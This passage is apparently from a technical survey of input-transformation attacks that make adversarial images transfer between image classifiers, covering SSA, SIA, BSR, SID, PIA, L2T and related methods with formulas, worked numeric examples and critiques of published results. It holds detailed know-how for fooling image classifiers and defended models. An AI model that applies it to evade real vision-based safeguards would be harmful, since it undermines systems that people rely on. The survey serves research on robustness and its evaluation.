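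The top row of the table shows that variation alone isn't enough. Copies with only noise added reached 49.7% on Inception-v4, while SI reached 69.7% in the same paper. The gap was much smaller on ResNet-101, where noise reached 61.9% and SI 63.8%. Noise might do better combined with SI's scaled copies, which Admix includes. Foolmix, which blends the image with random blocks of pixels, averages 53.1% in the 2026 benchmark, close to Admix and well above MI-FGSM's 38.3%. It also blends gradients computed for random labels, so the blocks may not account for all of the gain.

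*Boosting the Transferability of Adversarial Examples via Local Mixup* (Liu and Lyu, 2024) also mixes an image only with itself. Liu and Lyu argue that transformed copies of one image are too similar, and that using the same step size for every region wastes part of the perturbation. Their attack makes ten transformed copies, pairs them at random and blends a large patch of one copy into another. With ResNet-50 as the surrogate and a budget of about 18, it fooled DenseNet-121 on 90.8% of the images. The best of the five earlier attacks they tested reached 76.6%, also with ten copies. Admix was not among the five. The new attack also changes the loss and the step-size rule, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of mixing.

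## Transforming images in the frequency domain (SSA)

Resizing, dimming and mixing all act on pixels. Long, Zhang and colleagues (2022) argue in *Frequency Domain Model Augmentation for Adversarial Attack* that copies made this way differ too little to simulate different models. Their spectrum simulation attack (SSA) rewrites the image as a sum of wave patterns, randomly changes the strength of each pattern, and converts the result back into pixels before computing the gradient.

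### The discrete cosine transform

The discrete cosine transform (DCT) does the rewriting. It replaces a set of pixel values with the same number of coefficients, each of which gives the strength of one pattern. A row of two pixels, a and b, needs only two patterns, one in which the pixels are equal and one in which they are opposite:

$$\text{coarse} = \frac{a+b}{\sqrt 2}, \qquad \text{fine} = \frac{a-b}{\sqrt 2}$$

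Pixels of 100 and 60 give coefficients of 113.1 and 28.3. Dividing the sum of the coefficients by √2 gives back 100, and dividing their difference by √2 gives back 60. A row of four pixels has four patterns, whose signs, from coarse to fine, are (+,+,+,+), (+,+,−,−), (+,−,−,+) and (+,−,+,−).

For a whole image x, the transform works along rows and columns at once:

$$D(x) = A\,x\,A^{\top}, \qquad x = A^{\top} D(x)\, A$$

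The rows of the matrix A hold the patterns. Each colour channel of a 299×299 image has 89,401 coefficients. The top left coefficient is proportional to the channel's average brightness, and the patterns get finer towards the bottom right. In photographs, the largest coefficients are mostly near the top left. The transform loses no information and preserves the sum of squares. For the two pixels and their two coefficients, both sums are 13,600 before rounding.

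### One step of the attack

SSA makes each transformed copy with the formula

$$T(x) = D^{-1}\big(D(x+\xi)\odot M\big)$$

Here ξ is random Gaussian noise, M holds one random factor per coefficient, and ⊙ multiplies entry by entry. The attacker draws each factor uniformly between 1 − ρ and 1 + ρ. By default, ρ is 0.5 and the noise has a standard deviation σ of 16 brightness levels, the same as the perturbation budget. In the two-pixel example, one draw might look like this:

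| Stage | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 | Coarse coefficient | Fine coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current adversarial image | 100 | 60 | 113.1 | 28.3 |
| After adding noise of +5 and −5 | 105 | 55 | 113.1 | 35.4 |
| After multiplying by 0.9 and 1.2 | 102 | 42 | 101.8 | 42.4 |

The surrogate processes the pixels in the last row. The chain rule then multiplies the frequencies of its gradient by the same factors:

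$$\nabla_x J(f(T(x)), y) = D^{-1}\Big(M \odot D\big(\nabla_u J(f(u), y)\big)\Big)\Big|_{u=T(x)}$$

If the gradient at the copy is 1 for the first pixel and 9 for the second, the gradient for the original pixels is −0.3 and 9.3, so the first changes sign. The attacker averages the gradients of 20 such copies and takes an ordinary step, with or without momentum, so a ten-step attack needs 200 gradient evaluations. With Inception-v3 as the surrogate, the transforms alone took 0.60 of the 1.89 seconds that Long and colleagues needed per image.

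The factors have a mean of 1, and the average of 20 of them typically differs from 1 by only about 6%. If the surrogate's gradient were the same at every copy, SSA would come close to using the plain gradient, so most of SSA's effect must come from differences in the gradient between copies.

In Long and colleagues' pictures, the transformation mainly changes the colours. This is expected, since a factor of 0.5 on the coarsest coefficient halves the average brightness of one colour channel. If all the factors were equal, the rescaling would match SI's intensity scaling.

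### The spectrum saliency map

Long and colleagues based SSA on what they call the spectrum saliency map, the gradient of the loss with respect to the DCT coefficients:

$$S = \frac{\partial J(f(D^{-1}(V)), y)}{\partial V}\Big|_{V=D(x)}$$

Each entry in a map gives the rate at which the loss rises as one pattern gets stronger. Long and colleagues averaged the maps over all test images for Inception-v3, Inception-v4, ResNet-152 and the defended model IncRes-v2ens, and the four averages look clearly different. They conclude that models rely on different frequencies, even though the models attend to similar regions of a picture. The claim about similar regions conflicts with Dong and colleagues' explanation of TI, in which defended models rely on different regions.

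The average map over five SSA copies covers almost everything that stands out in the other models' maps, while the averages for SI and Admix copies cover less. This is the evidence that random rescaling makes one surrogate resemble several.

The spectrum saliency map S isn't strong evidence that the transformation makes the surrogate more like a target model. Because the DCT preserves lengths and angles, S equals D(∇ₓJ), the ordinary pixel gradient rewritten as frequencies. The map is still useful for averaging across images, since each entry refers to the same pattern in every image. But Long and colleagues compare the maps by eye, and a map that covers every frequency would cover the map of any model, whether or not the attack transfers to it. They prove only that the transformation changes the surrogate's map, not that it moves the map closer to a target's.

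The SSA paper also reports that flipping an image horizontally changes the pixel gradient a lot but hardly changes the frequency map, and it takes this as a sign that pixel-based analysis is unreliable. But flipping a row only reverses the sign of every second frequency coefficient. For a row of two pixels with values 100 and 60, swapping them changes the second coefficient from 28.3 to −28.3 and leaves the first at 113.1. The stability therefore comes mostly from the transform and is little evidence of how models differ.

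### Results on normally trained and defended targets

Long and colleagues used the competition images and the usual settings. The table shows success rates with Inception-v3 as the surrogate. Variance tuning, included for comparison, corrects the gradient using 20 random points near the image.

| Attack | Gradient evaluations per step | Inception-v4 | Inception-ResNet-v2 | ResNet-152 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
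| MI-FGSM | 1 | 50.6% | 47.2% | 40.6% |
| SSA without momentum | 20 | 65.0% | 58.9% | 50.3% |
| SI-NI-FGSM | 5 | 76.0% | 75.8% | 67.7% |
| Variance tuning with momentum | about 20 | 75.0% | 69.6% | 62.7% |
| SSA with momentum | 20 | 88.2% | 85.8% | 81.0% |

SSA beats variance tuning by 13 to 18 points with about the same computation, so extra gradient evaluations can't fully explain its success. It also depends heavily on momentum. Without momentum, SSA does worse than SI-NI-FGSM, which has momentum and uses a quarter as many gradient evaluations.

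In their main comparison on defended targets, Long and colleagues added SSA to TI and DI, which raised the average success rate over nine defences from 39.0% to 74.7% with Inception-v3 as the surrogate. Adding Admix instead of SSA raised it to 66.1%.

Two other groups tested SSA with momentum but without these additions, using Inception-v3 as the surrogate and the default settings. Their results disagree. *Exploring Frequencies via Feature Mixing and Meta-Learning for Improving Adversarial Transferability* (Weng, Luo and Li, 2024) reports that SSA performed much better than Admix. *Boosting Adversarial Transferability via High-Frequency Augmentation and Hierarchical-Gradient Fusion* (Zheng, Wan and colleagues, 2025) reports almost no difference between the two.

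| Test | Target | Admix | SSA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weng and colleagues | Inc-v3ens3 | 44.3% | 56.4% |
| Weng and colleagues | IncRes-v2ens | 24.5% | 36.2% |
| Zheng and colleagues | Inc-v3ens3 | 40.1% | 40.6% |
| Zheng and colleagues | IncRes-v2ens | 21.1% | 23.3% |

The groups used different images, but this probably explains only a small part of the gap, because SSA's results differ by 13 to 16 points between them and Admix's by only about 4. The range of the pixel values may also contribute. Long and colleagues' pseudocode keeps them between 0 and 1, while Zheng and colleagues worked in TensorFlow, where the Inception networks usually take values from −1 to 1. On that scale the average of a channel is often near zero, so multiplying the average by a random factor changes the brightness much less.

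The results on the denoiser HGD differ even more. In Zheng and colleagues' tests, SSA fooled it 14.5% of the time and Admix 21.4%. In the 2026 benchmark by Wang, Ge and colleagues, which used ResNet-50 as the surrogate, SSA fooled it 72.9% of the time and Admix 50.7%. SSA averaged 68.7% over all 13 models in that benchmark, 12 points above Admix, and had a similar lead on vision transformers. Against the adversarially trained model, SSA reached only 46.0%, compared with 40.6% for MI-FGSM.

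### What the noise and the rescaling contribute

Long and colleagues tested SSA without momentum, removing the noise and the rescaling in turn. The noise and the rescaling each improved transfer, and using both worked best. When they varied one setting and fixed the other, success on normally trained targets peaked at a noise level of about 16 and at ρ = 0.5. More copies always helped, but only slightly beyond 20.

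The default values suggest why the noise and the rescaling work well together. The noise changes every coefficient by about 16, regardless of its size. The rescaling changes each coefficient by about 29% of its size, which exceeds 16 only for coefficients larger than about 55. In a photograph, most coefficients for fine detail are probably much smaller than that, so the noise causes most of the variation in fine detail and the rescaling causes most of the variation in coarse structure.

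Another test left out the DCT and multiplied the pixels directly by the random factors. The original SSA did better with all four surrogates. With Inception-v3 as the surrogate, it led by an average of 15 points over six networks. One of the six was Inception-v3 itself, which both versions presumably fool almost every time, so the lead on the five unseen networks was probably closer to 18 points.

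The DCT preserves the sum of squares, so the random factors in this test change the image by the same expected amount in both versions, and Gaussian noise has the same distribution in pixels as in coefficients. The two versions differ only in the shape of the change. Rescaling pixels produces fine speckle, while rescaling frequencies produces broad shifts in brightness and colour, which are closer to the differences between real photographs.

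JPEG compression and some earlier attacks cut the image into small blocks before applying the DCT. Long and colleagues tried blocks from 8×8 pixels up to the full image, and the full image gave the highest success rates. Each small block gets its own random brightness, which creates edges that the original picture doesn't have and may explain the lower success rates.

### Low or high frequencies

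Later attacks often concentrate on one part of the spectrum, but the part varies between attacks. *Bag of Tricks to Boost Adversarial Transferability* (2024) reports that SSA works best when it transforms all frequencies, but that changing high frequencies helps more than changing low ones. An extended version, SSA+, adds scaling, dropout and noise in the high-frequency band and improves on SSA by 5.36%. Mixed-Frequency Inputs adds high-frequency components from other images. In the 2026 benchmark it averages 67.8%, about the same as SSA, but does better against randomised smoothing (44.7% against 36.5%) and the purifier DiffPure (46.5% against 35.0%).

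Weng and colleagues found that focusing on low frequencies helps against some targets. They used a wavelet transform, which splits an image into a half-resolution coarse version and three sets of local details. If the surrogate processes only the coarse part of the adversarial image, the perturbation transfers better to defended models and worse to normally trained ones. By the chain rule, the gradient also loses its fine detail, much as in TI.

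The full attack uses both versions of the image and also mixes features inside the surrogate. With about the same computation as SSA, it raised the success rate on IncRes-v2ens from 36.2% to 69.8%, although the feature mixing accounts for part of this gain.

The main experiments on frequency bands used these models:

| Experiment | What it varied | Surrogates | Targets | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
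| Sharma and colleagues | Frequencies allowed in the perturbation | Inception-v3, a group of three normal networks, and adversarially trained ones | IncRes-v2ens, alone and behind four defences | Low frequencies best |
| Sharma and colleagues | The same | The same | NASNet, normally trained | No gain from low frequencies |
| Weng and colleagues | Frequencies of the adversarial image that the surrogate processes | Inception-v3, ResNet-101 | Four adversarially trained models | Low frequencies better |
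| Weng and colleagues | The same | The same | Four normally trained models, including the surrogate | Full image better |
| Luo and colleagues | Noise in the copies used to find important features | Inception-v3 | Seven other models | Noise in high frequencies helps |

The last row comes from *Disrupting Semantic and Abstract Features for Better Adversarial Transferability* (Luo, Ge and colleagues, 2025). They added noise to a square of high-frequency coefficients, and transfer improved as the square grew from 40 to 240 coefficients per side. A larger square also adds more noise and includes lower frequencies, so the trend doesn't show that high frequencies are special. Adding noise to a low-frequency square of the same size would have been a useful control.

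Zheng and colleagues also favour high frequencies, assuming that adversarial training makes models more robust at low ones. Sharma and colleagues found the opposite when they tested low-frequency perturbations on adversarially trained models. In Zheng and colleagues' tests, their attack averages 68.1% over eight defences, against 34.1% for SSA, but this result gives little support to their assumption. As printed, their formula weights the noise by pixel position before the Fourier transform, which makes it stronger towards the bottom right of the picture, not at high frequencies. The attack also blurs the gradient at several resolutions and gives the coarser ones more weight. This could explain much of the gain, given how much TI's blur helped on similar targets.

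There is fairly good evidence that low-frequency perturbations help against defended targets. Two groups found this pattern with different transforms, and *Low-Mid Adversarial Perturbation against Unauthorized Face Recognition System* (2022) offers a possible reason. It found that perturbations computed on an adversarially trained ImageNet model contained more low-frequency energy than those computed on a normally trained one. A smooth perturbation from an ordinary surrogate may therefore be closer to what a defended model is sensitive to. Normally trained models are also vulnerable at higher frequencies. Sharma and colleagues found that restricting the perturbation to low frequencies weakened an attack on NASNet that used the model's own gradients.

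The two sets of results may be compatible, because the findings in favour of high frequencies mostly concern the copies that the surrogate processes, not the perturbation that the attacker submits. *Frequency-Domain Regularized Adversarial Alignment for Transferable Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (2026), which studies attacks on multimodal language models, attributes the surrogate-specific part of the gradient mainly to high frequencies. If that also holds for image classifiers, varying the fine detail from copy to copy would make this part of the gradient inconsistent, and averaging the gradients would remove much of it. The resulting perturbation would be coarser, even though the attacker varied the high frequencies. Comparing the DCTs of finished perturbations could test this, since SSA's should then contain less fine detail than MI-FGSM's.

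## Block-wise, geometric and learned transformations

Most of the methods above apply one change to the whole image. Later attacks enlarged the set of possible copies in two ways. Some change different parts of the image separately or distort its geometry. Others keep a pool of operations and try to pick good ones for each image or each step. Papers on both kinds report large gains, but these attacks also average over many copies, so comparisons need to separate the effect of better transformations from that of extra computation.

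### A different operation in every block (SIA)

*Structure Invariant Transformation for better Adversarial Transferability* (Wang, Zhang and Zhang, 2023) assumes that the more a transformation alters an image without changing its meaning, the more it improves transferability. To support this, the paper compares the copies made by earlier attacks with the original images using LPIPS, a distance computed from the internal features of a small network. SI's copies scored 0.48 and Admix's 0.73, and Admix transferred better.

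This evidence is weak. SSA's copies scored 0.34, less than DI's 0.43, yet SSA was the best earlier attack in most of the paper's own tests. LPIPS also compares each copy with the original, not with the other copies, so turning every picture upside down would score high but add no variety. The attacks also average over different numbers of copies per step (15 for Admix, 5 for SI and one for DI), which could explain much of the ranking.

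The resulting attack is better than the argument for it. The structure invariant attack (SIA) cuts the current adversarial image into 3×3 blocks at random positions and applies one randomly chosen operation to each block:

| Operation | Effect on the block |
|---|---|
| Vertical shift, horizontal shift | Pixels move a random distance, and those that leave on one side return on the other |
| Vertical flip, horizontal flip | The block becomes its mirror image |
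| Rotation | The block turns by exactly 180°, so no pixels drop out |
| Scaling | Every pixel value shrinks by one random factor between 0 and 1 |
| Noise | Each pixel gains a random value between 0 and 1, with the result clipped to that range |
| Resizing | The block shrinks and returns to its old size, which blurs it |
| DCT | The highest 40% of frequencies disappear |
| Dropout | 10% of the pixels become zero |

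The noise range may be a misprint. Taken literally, it would clip a mid-grey pixel to white half the time, and no gradient passes back through a clipped pixel.

Ten operations on nine blocks give a billion combinations, before counting the random distances and factors. SIA makes 20 such copies per step, averages their gradients and takes an ordinary MI-FGSM step. Each block's gradient returns through that block's own operation, as in this row of six pixels cut into three blocks:

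| | Block 1 (flip) | Block 2 (scaling by ½) | Block 3 (dropout) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original pixels | 0.2, 0.4 | 0.6, 0.8 | 0.5, 0.1 |
| Copy | 0.4, 0.2 | 0.3, 0.4 | 0.5, 0 |
| Gradient at the copy | 3, −1 | 4, −2 | 1, 5 |
| Gradient for the original | −1, 3 | 2, −1 | 1, 0 |

The blocks themselves stay in place. Wang, Zhang and Zhang define an image's structure as the relative positions of its block centres, and argue that people and networks can still recognise a dog as long as its body remains between its head and tail.

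With ResNet-18 as the surrogate, SIA fooled seven other networks 92.1% of the time on average, compared with 59.7% for MI-FGSM. Versions with only one kind of operation all beat MI-FGSM, and the weakest, which only removes high frequencies, reached 67.3%. Leaving out any one of SIA's ten operations lowered the average only slightly, to between 88.3% and 90.7%. Removing rotation or horizontal flips lowered it the most.

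Splitting the image into blocks seems to help SIA, beyond the variety of operations it uses. SIA did better than applying the random operations nine times to the whole image, but if those nine operations follow one another, they damage each pixel far more than SIA's single operation does. Varying the number of blocks is a cleaner control, because SIA with one block applies a single operation to the whole image. Success rose from one block to 3×3 blocks, then fell slightly up to 5×5. Success also depended on the number of copies, and rose from its lowest point at one copy until about 20.

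### Shuffling the blocks (BSR)

SIA keeps the arrangement of the image, while block shuffle and rotation (BSR), published a month earlier, deliberately breaks it. *Boosting Adversarial Transferability by Block Shuffle and Rotation* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2023) cuts the image into 2×2 blocks, shuffles them and rotates each by a random angle of up to 24° in either direction. Parts that rotate out of the frame are lost, and zeros fill the gaps. BSR also averages over 20 copies per step. The two papers share an author, Xiaosen Wang. Their attacks work about equally well despite relying on opposite principles, which weakens the case for both theories a little.

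Kunyu Wang and colleagues justify BSR with attention heatmaps. They noticed that the heatmaps of an adversarial image differ between surrogate and target, and that shuffling the image's blocks changes the surrogate's heatmap even after the heatmap's pieces are moved back into place. They infer that averaging over many arrangements makes the perturbation depend less on one heatmap. Dong and colleagues explain TI in much the same way, using similar class activation maps, and both explanations are weak because they rely on a handful of example maps.

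The results are strong but depend heavily on the surrogate. Each cell below averages three target models, either normally trained or ensemble adversarially trained.

| Surrogate | Admix, normal targets | BSR, normal targets | Admix, defended targets | BSR, defended targets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception-v3 | 79.0% | 93.8% | 32.1% | 45.3% |
| Inception-v4 | 84.4% | 92.6% | 46.5% | 48.0% |
| Inception-ResNet-v2 | 86.4% | 93.0% | 56.5% | 61.8% |
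| ResNet-101 | 81.8% | 96.8% | 42.1% | 69.7% |

On defended targets, BSR's lead ranges from 1.5 points with Inception-v4 to almost 28 with ResNet-101. The paper doesn't explain this spread. BSR uses 20 copies and Admix 15, and the extra copies could account for a lead of 1.5 points but hardly for one of 28. The paper also compares BSR with PAM, which blends the image towards plain colours, but gives PAM 12 copies instead of the 32 its developers used.

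Shuffling alone and rotation alone each improved on MI-FGSM, and the combination did best. Transfer was poorest with a single block, which leaves only rotation of the whole image. Splitting the image into a grid finer than 3×3 or rotating by more than 24° lowered the success rate. Five copies were enough to beat MI-FGSM, and the gains levelled off at about 20.

### The same number of copies

*Leveraging Spatial Invariance to Boost Adversarial Transferability* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, ICCV 2025) makes a fairer comparison by giving SSA, SIA, BSR and its own attack, Spatial Invariance Diversity (SID), 20 copies each.

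SID is based on the fact that a good classifier recognises an object wherever it appears in the image. It makes 20 copies of the image, shrinks each one, pads it back to full size at a random position and sometimes flips it. The side of copy n is multiplied by 1 − 0.1·n/20, so the last copy's side is 10% shorter than the original's. A 299-pixel side shrinks to 269 pixels, so the picture can move by at most 30 pixels. The paper criticises earlier attacks for keeping the object in one place, but DI's padding moves it about as far.

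The more unusual part of SID is its local fusion, which mixes an image with itself, as local mixup does. The attack divides the image into a 2×2 grid of blocks and alters each block with probability one half. It combines each altered block with a miniature of the whole image, either blending the two equally or taking only the fine detail from the miniature. A photograph of a dog may therefore have a small, faint second dog in one corner.

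The table shows success rates with Inception-v3 as the surrogate.

| Target | SSA | SIA | BSR | SID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception-v4 | 88.1% | 95.2% | 96.2% | 97.3% |
| ResNet-152 | 81.0% | 88.9% | 87.1% | 92.0% |
| ViT-B (vision transformer) | 39.2% | 46.4% | 47.0% | 58.1% |
| Inc-v3ens3 | 56.8% | 61.6% | 55.0% | 77.3% |
| IncRes-v2ens | 35.7% | 36.9% | 29.3% | 52.8% |

On normally trained targets, SIA leads SSA by seven or eight points with the same number of copies, so block-wise operations seem to help there. On adversarially trained targets, the advantage mostly disappears. Averaged over the three such targets and the four convolutional surrogates in the paper, SIA scores 51.1% and SSA 51.0%. SSA may have been run at a disadvantage, because Zhou and colleagues list its noise level as 1.6, a tenth of the default, though that could be a misprint.

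SID's lead over BSR is probably smaller than the SID paper claims. For the three Inception surrogates, its BSR figures match those in the BSR paper to the decimal on all 15 shared combinations of surrogate and target. The BSR paper used a different set of images, so these figures almost certainly don't come from the same experiment as SID's. On the defended models, SID leads BSR by 16 to 23 points with those three surrogates. The lead falls to about 8 points with ResNet-50 and 6 with ViT-B, for which the BSR paper has no figures to copy.

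In a control that most papers leave out, Zhou and colleagues also gave DI as many copies per step as SID and switched off SID's local fusion. SID's gradual shrinking still transferred better than DI to several models. The design of the copies therefore matters even between two attacks that both resize and pad. However, SID also flips the image and DI doesn't, which may explain part of the difference. In a separate test, fusion helped more on normally trained targets and shrinking more on adversarially trained ones.

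### Warping, stretching and tilting

Several attacks warp the image instead of dividing it into blocks. DeCoWA applies a constrained warp that distorts regions differently and is meant to keep the object recognisable. *Perspective-Invariant Attack with Enhanced Transferability of Adversarial Examples* (Liang, Cao and Xiao, 2026) reports that DeCoWA performs about as well as SIA and BSR.

Liu, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Frontend Response-Oriented Input Transformation for Transferable Adversarial Attacks*, stretch some strips of the image and squeeze others. Suppose a picture is 300 pixels wide and the random cuts fall at 60 and 210, so the strips are 60, 150 and 90 pixels wide. The attack draws a score for each strip, say 0.5, 0.4 and 0.6, and divides by their sum to get each strip's share of the new width:

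| | Strip 1 | Strip 2 | Strip 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old width | 60 | 150 | 90 |
| Score | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Share of the width | 33% | 27% | 40% |
| New width | 100 | 80 | 120 |

The scores don't depend on the old widths, so narrow strips tend to grow and wide ones to shrink. The attack can do the same along the height, and then it tilts the whole picture as if the camera had moved. Liu and colleagues call the combination FRO. They argue that copies help when they change how a network's early layers respond in ways that other architectures share.

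Tilting is the whole of the perspective-invariant attack (PIA) by Liang and colleagues. A perspective transformation moves the pixel at position (u, v) to

$$u' = \frac{a_1 u + a_2 v + a_3}{s}, \qquad v' = \frac{a_4 u + a_5 v + a_6}{s}, \qquad s = 1 + a_7 u + a_8 v$$

Rotation, resizing and shifting use only the six numbers in the numerators. The last two, which set the denominator s, make one side of the image look further away than the other. The new positions of the image's four corners determine all eight numbers, because each corner gives two equations. PIA moves each corner by up to 30% of the image's side, or about 90 pixels for a 299-pixel side, and crops whatever falls outside the frame.

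PIA places the four corners of the image independently in 40% of its copies. The corners form a parallelogram in another 30% and a rectangle in 20%, and the remaining 10% only shift the image. Liang and colleagues justify this mixture by calculating that four random corners form an exact parallelogram only about 14 times in a million. But a near-parallelogram has almost the same effect on a network as an exact one, so independent corners would miss less than the calculation suggests.

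The next table gives their success rates with ResNet-50 as the surrogate. The last column is the average over all seven unseen targets. PIA-Mix fills each set of 20 copies with a random mixture of PIA and SID.

| Attack | Inception-v3 | ViT | ConViT | Average of seven |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DI | 76.1% | 29.7% | 19.8% | 54.3% |
| SIA | 96.2% | 45.6% | 39.0% | 72.6% |
| BSR | 95.5% | 48.8% | 40.6% | 73.8% |
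| DeCoWA | 95.9% | 53.3% | 41.1% | 73.9% |
| SID | 97.9% | 58.1% | 52.8% | 79.7% |
| PIA | 98.1% | 60.0% | 54.3% | 80.5% |
| PIA-Mix | 98.5% | 64.5% | 58.5% | 83.5% |

Nearly all the differences among the newer attacks appear on vision transformers such as ViT and ConViT. PIA leads SID by less than a point here and by at most about 1.2 points with the other three surrogates, which is too little to rank them on 1,000 images. PIA-Mix scores three points higher than PIA without using more copies, which is better evidence that the kind of copy matters.

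The same paper compares types of distortion on ConViT. Attacks succeeded 13.7% of the time without a transformation, 23.0% with an elastic warp, 37.5% with a smoother warp (thin plate splines), 41.3% with a combination of shifting, scaling, rotating and shearing, and 49.3% with a perspective change. Liang and colleagues conclude that distortions more flexible than perspective don't help. This may be true, but warps and perspective changes have no common scale of strength, so the test could be comparing a well-tuned perspective change with a badly tuned warp.

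The number of copies still has a large effect. Another of their results, labelled "MI-PIA", averages 58.0% on the seven unseen models, against 42.3% for MI-FGSM and 80.5% for full PIA. If MI-PIA uses one copy per step, as seems likely, more than half of PIA's gain over MI-FGSM comes from averaging. Liu and colleagues tested between 10 and 101 copies and found that success generally increased with the number of copies for all the attacks they tested. When FRO, SID, SIA, DeCoWA and OPS each used 21 copies, FRO had the best result in 31 of 51 combinations of surrogate and unseen target.

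### Networks that choose the transformation (ATTA and AITL)

The second group of attacks looks for the most useful operations instead of drawing them blindly. The adversarial transformation-enhanced transfer attack (ATTA) trains a network to do the defender's job. As Wang, Zhang and Zhang describe it, this network learns to destroy the perturbation, and the attacker then looks for a perturbation that survives. In outline, with T_θ for the network and θ for its parameters, the attacker solves

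$$\max_{x^{adv}} \; \min_{\theta} \; J(f(T_\theta(x^{adv})), y)$$

under the usual budget. SIA and BSR maximise an average over random changes, while ATTA prepares for the worst change that its network can find. The network has to have limits for this to work. If it could restore the clean image exactly, no perturbation would survive and the attacker would have nothing to optimise.

The adaptive image transformation learner (AITL) uses ordinary image operations but trains a network, before the attack can start, to predict which combination suits each image. *Learning to Transform Dynamically for Better Adversarial Transferability* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues) argues that a prediction made for the clean image can't adapt as the attack changes that image, so the best combination for the first step may be a poor one later.

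They illustrate this with five operations, using ResNet-18 as the surrogate and nine target models. In one-step attacks, shuffling did best on average. In two-step attacks, the best sequence for one image was cropping followed by scaling, which fooled six targets. In three-step attacks, one of the 125 possible sequences fooled all nine. The example shows that order matters, but they chose the best sequences by their results on the targets, which a real attacker can't do. The best of 125 attempts would also look good by chance.

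### One L2T update

Learning to Transform (L2T), an attack by Zhu and colleagues, assigns a probability to every operation and uses the surrogate's loss to adjust these probabilities during the attack. It needs no extra network. L2T chooses from 100 operations, in ten categories with ten settings each. At each step, it draws ten sequences of two operations and applies each sequence to the current adversarial image.

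A smaller case with four operations and three sequences shows the steps. All four operations start with a probability of 0.25:

| Sequence | Surrogate's loss | Gradient at one pixel |
|---|---|---|
| Rotate, then scale | 2 | 3 |
| Scale, then crop | 4 | −5 |
| Rotate, then crop | 1 | 1 |

The image comes first. The three gradients average −0.33, so without momentum from earlier steps the pixel goes down by 1.6 brightness levels. L2T then updates the probabilities. The chance of drawing a sequence φ is the product of its operations' probabilities, P(φ) = p₁p₂, and the gradient for operation o is

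$$g_o = \sum_{l} J(f(\varphi_l(x^{adv})), y)\;\frac{\partial P(\varphi_l)}{\partial p_o}$$

For a sequence of two different operations, the derivative is simply the probability of the other one, 0.25 in this example. The algorithm evaluates the losses after updating the image, and the example assumes that they are still 2, 4 and 1. With a learning rate of 0.01, the new probabilities are:

| Operation | Gradient | New value | After rescaling to sum to 1 |
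|---|---|---|---|
| Rotate | (2 + 1) · 0.25 = 0.75 | 0.2575 | 0.249 |
| Scale | (2 + 4) · 0.25 = 1.50 | 0.2650 | 0.256 |
| Crop | (4 + 1) · 0.25 = 1.25 | 0.2625 | 0.254 |
| Mix | 0 | 0.2500 | 0.242 |

The next step draws its sequences from the last column. Scaling has become slightly more likely because it was in the sequence with the highest loss. Mixing has become less likely only because it was not drawn. Cross-entropy is never negative, so every drawn operation gains something, even a poor one.

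### How much L2T learns

By these formulas, L2T can't learn much in ten steps. It makes 200 draws from 100 operations, so each operation is drawn about twice. If the probabilities start near 0.01 and the loss is 10, one draw raises a probability by 0.001, and the sampler stays fairly close to uniformly random. The real code may learn faster. The published algorithm initializes p from a normal distribution, which can give negative values, so the code must convert p to probabilities in some way the paper doesn't specify.

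Yet Zhu and colleagues report a large benefit from learning. With ResNet-18 as the surrogate, L2T averages 90.0% and random choice 52.4%, and the gap is 31 to 39 points for the other surrogates. Random choice itself is unlikely to explain the low score, since SIA also picks its operations at random and averaged 92.1% from the same surrogate, though against a different set of targets. The random version may have used only one transformed copy per step. L2T with one sequence per step reached 75.7%, so an unequal number of copies would explain only part of the gap.

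Composition probably contributes more than the paper suggests. Using two operations per sequence instead of one raised the average on unseen models from 80.9% to 89.0%, while going from two to five added only 2.3 points. Increasing the number of sequences from one to 20 raised the average from 75.7% to 91.1%, and another 30 added 1.5 points. L2T used ten sequences in its main tests, while SIA and BSR used 20 copies each, and it still beat both with every surrogate. Extra gradient evaluations therefore don't explain its lead over these two, although the probability update seems to need ten more forward passes per step. L2T's smallest lead over the strongest rival was 2.1 points, with Inception-v3 as the surrogate.

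L2T also keeps improving with more attack steps. With ResNet-18 as the surrogate, its average success rate rose from 89.5% after 10 steps to 94.8% after 100, while Admix stayed at about 71% and SSA fell from 73% to 70%. A large pool of operations may take longer to exhaust, which would fit the overfitting explanation.

OPS combines many transformation operators with random perturbations of the image, and treats each combination as a slightly different surrogate. In Liang and colleagues' tests with ResNet-50, it fooled the seven unseen targets 92.2% of the time, compared with 89.5% for L2T and 80.5% for PIA. Its advantage over PIA was largest on ConViT, at 82.7% to 54.3%. But Liang and colleagues note that search methods like L2T and OPS usually need far more computation than attacks with a single transformation. When Liu and colleagues limited every attack to 21 copies, OPS had fewer best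 results than FRO. Liu and colleagues were testing their own method, but the result still suggests that a good part of OPS's lead comes from extra computation.

### How much a copy can change

All these attacks need the surrogate to recognise at least some of what is in the transformed copy. Kunyu Wang and colleagues report that Inception-v3 classifies about 86.8% of BSR's copies correctly. Ge and colleagues measured a similar 88.2% for STM's blended style transfers, although the two successful attacks use very different transformations.

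Transfer success seems to decline gradually as the damage increases, so 87% shouldn't be read as a threshold. STM's stylised copies without blending were much harder to recognise, yet attacks using them still transferred better than attacks using copies with only noise added. BSR's slow decline beyond 24° and SIA's slight decline beyond 3×3 blocks also seem to fit this pattern. Finding the point where the benefit turns into harm would require measuring accuracy and transfer together while strengthening a single transformation.

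Misclassified copies also have a disproportionate influence on the average gradient. The gradient of the cross-entropy with respect to the class scores grows in proportion to 1 − p, where p is the surrogate's confidence in the correct label. Other things being equal, a copy with p = 0.10 counts 90 times as much in the average as one with p = 0.99 (0.90 versus 0.01). Two or three of BSR's 20 copies could therefore determine most of the first step. The imbalance fades once the surrogate misclassifies nearly all the copies.

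### When the label has a position

Flipping a photograph of a dog, or shuffling its blocks, does not change its label, "dog". In semantic segmentation, where the network labels every pixel, and object detection, where it draws a box around each object, the correct labels move with the image content. The standard objective, however, compares the network's output for the transformed image with the labels for the original.

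If a row of four pixels labelled sky, sky, car, car is flipped but the labels are not, a perfect network returns car, car, sky, sky, and all four answers count as wrong before the attack adds any perturbation. The gradient can then work against the attack. To raise the loss on "sky" for the first pixel, the attack can make the network more confident in "car", which is the correct answer for what that pixel now shows.

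The remedy is to apply the same movement to the labels:

$$\max_{x^{adv}} \; \mathbb{E}_{T\sim\mathcal{D}}\big[J(f(T(x^{adv})), T(y))\big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|x^{adv}-x\|_\infty \le \epsilon$$

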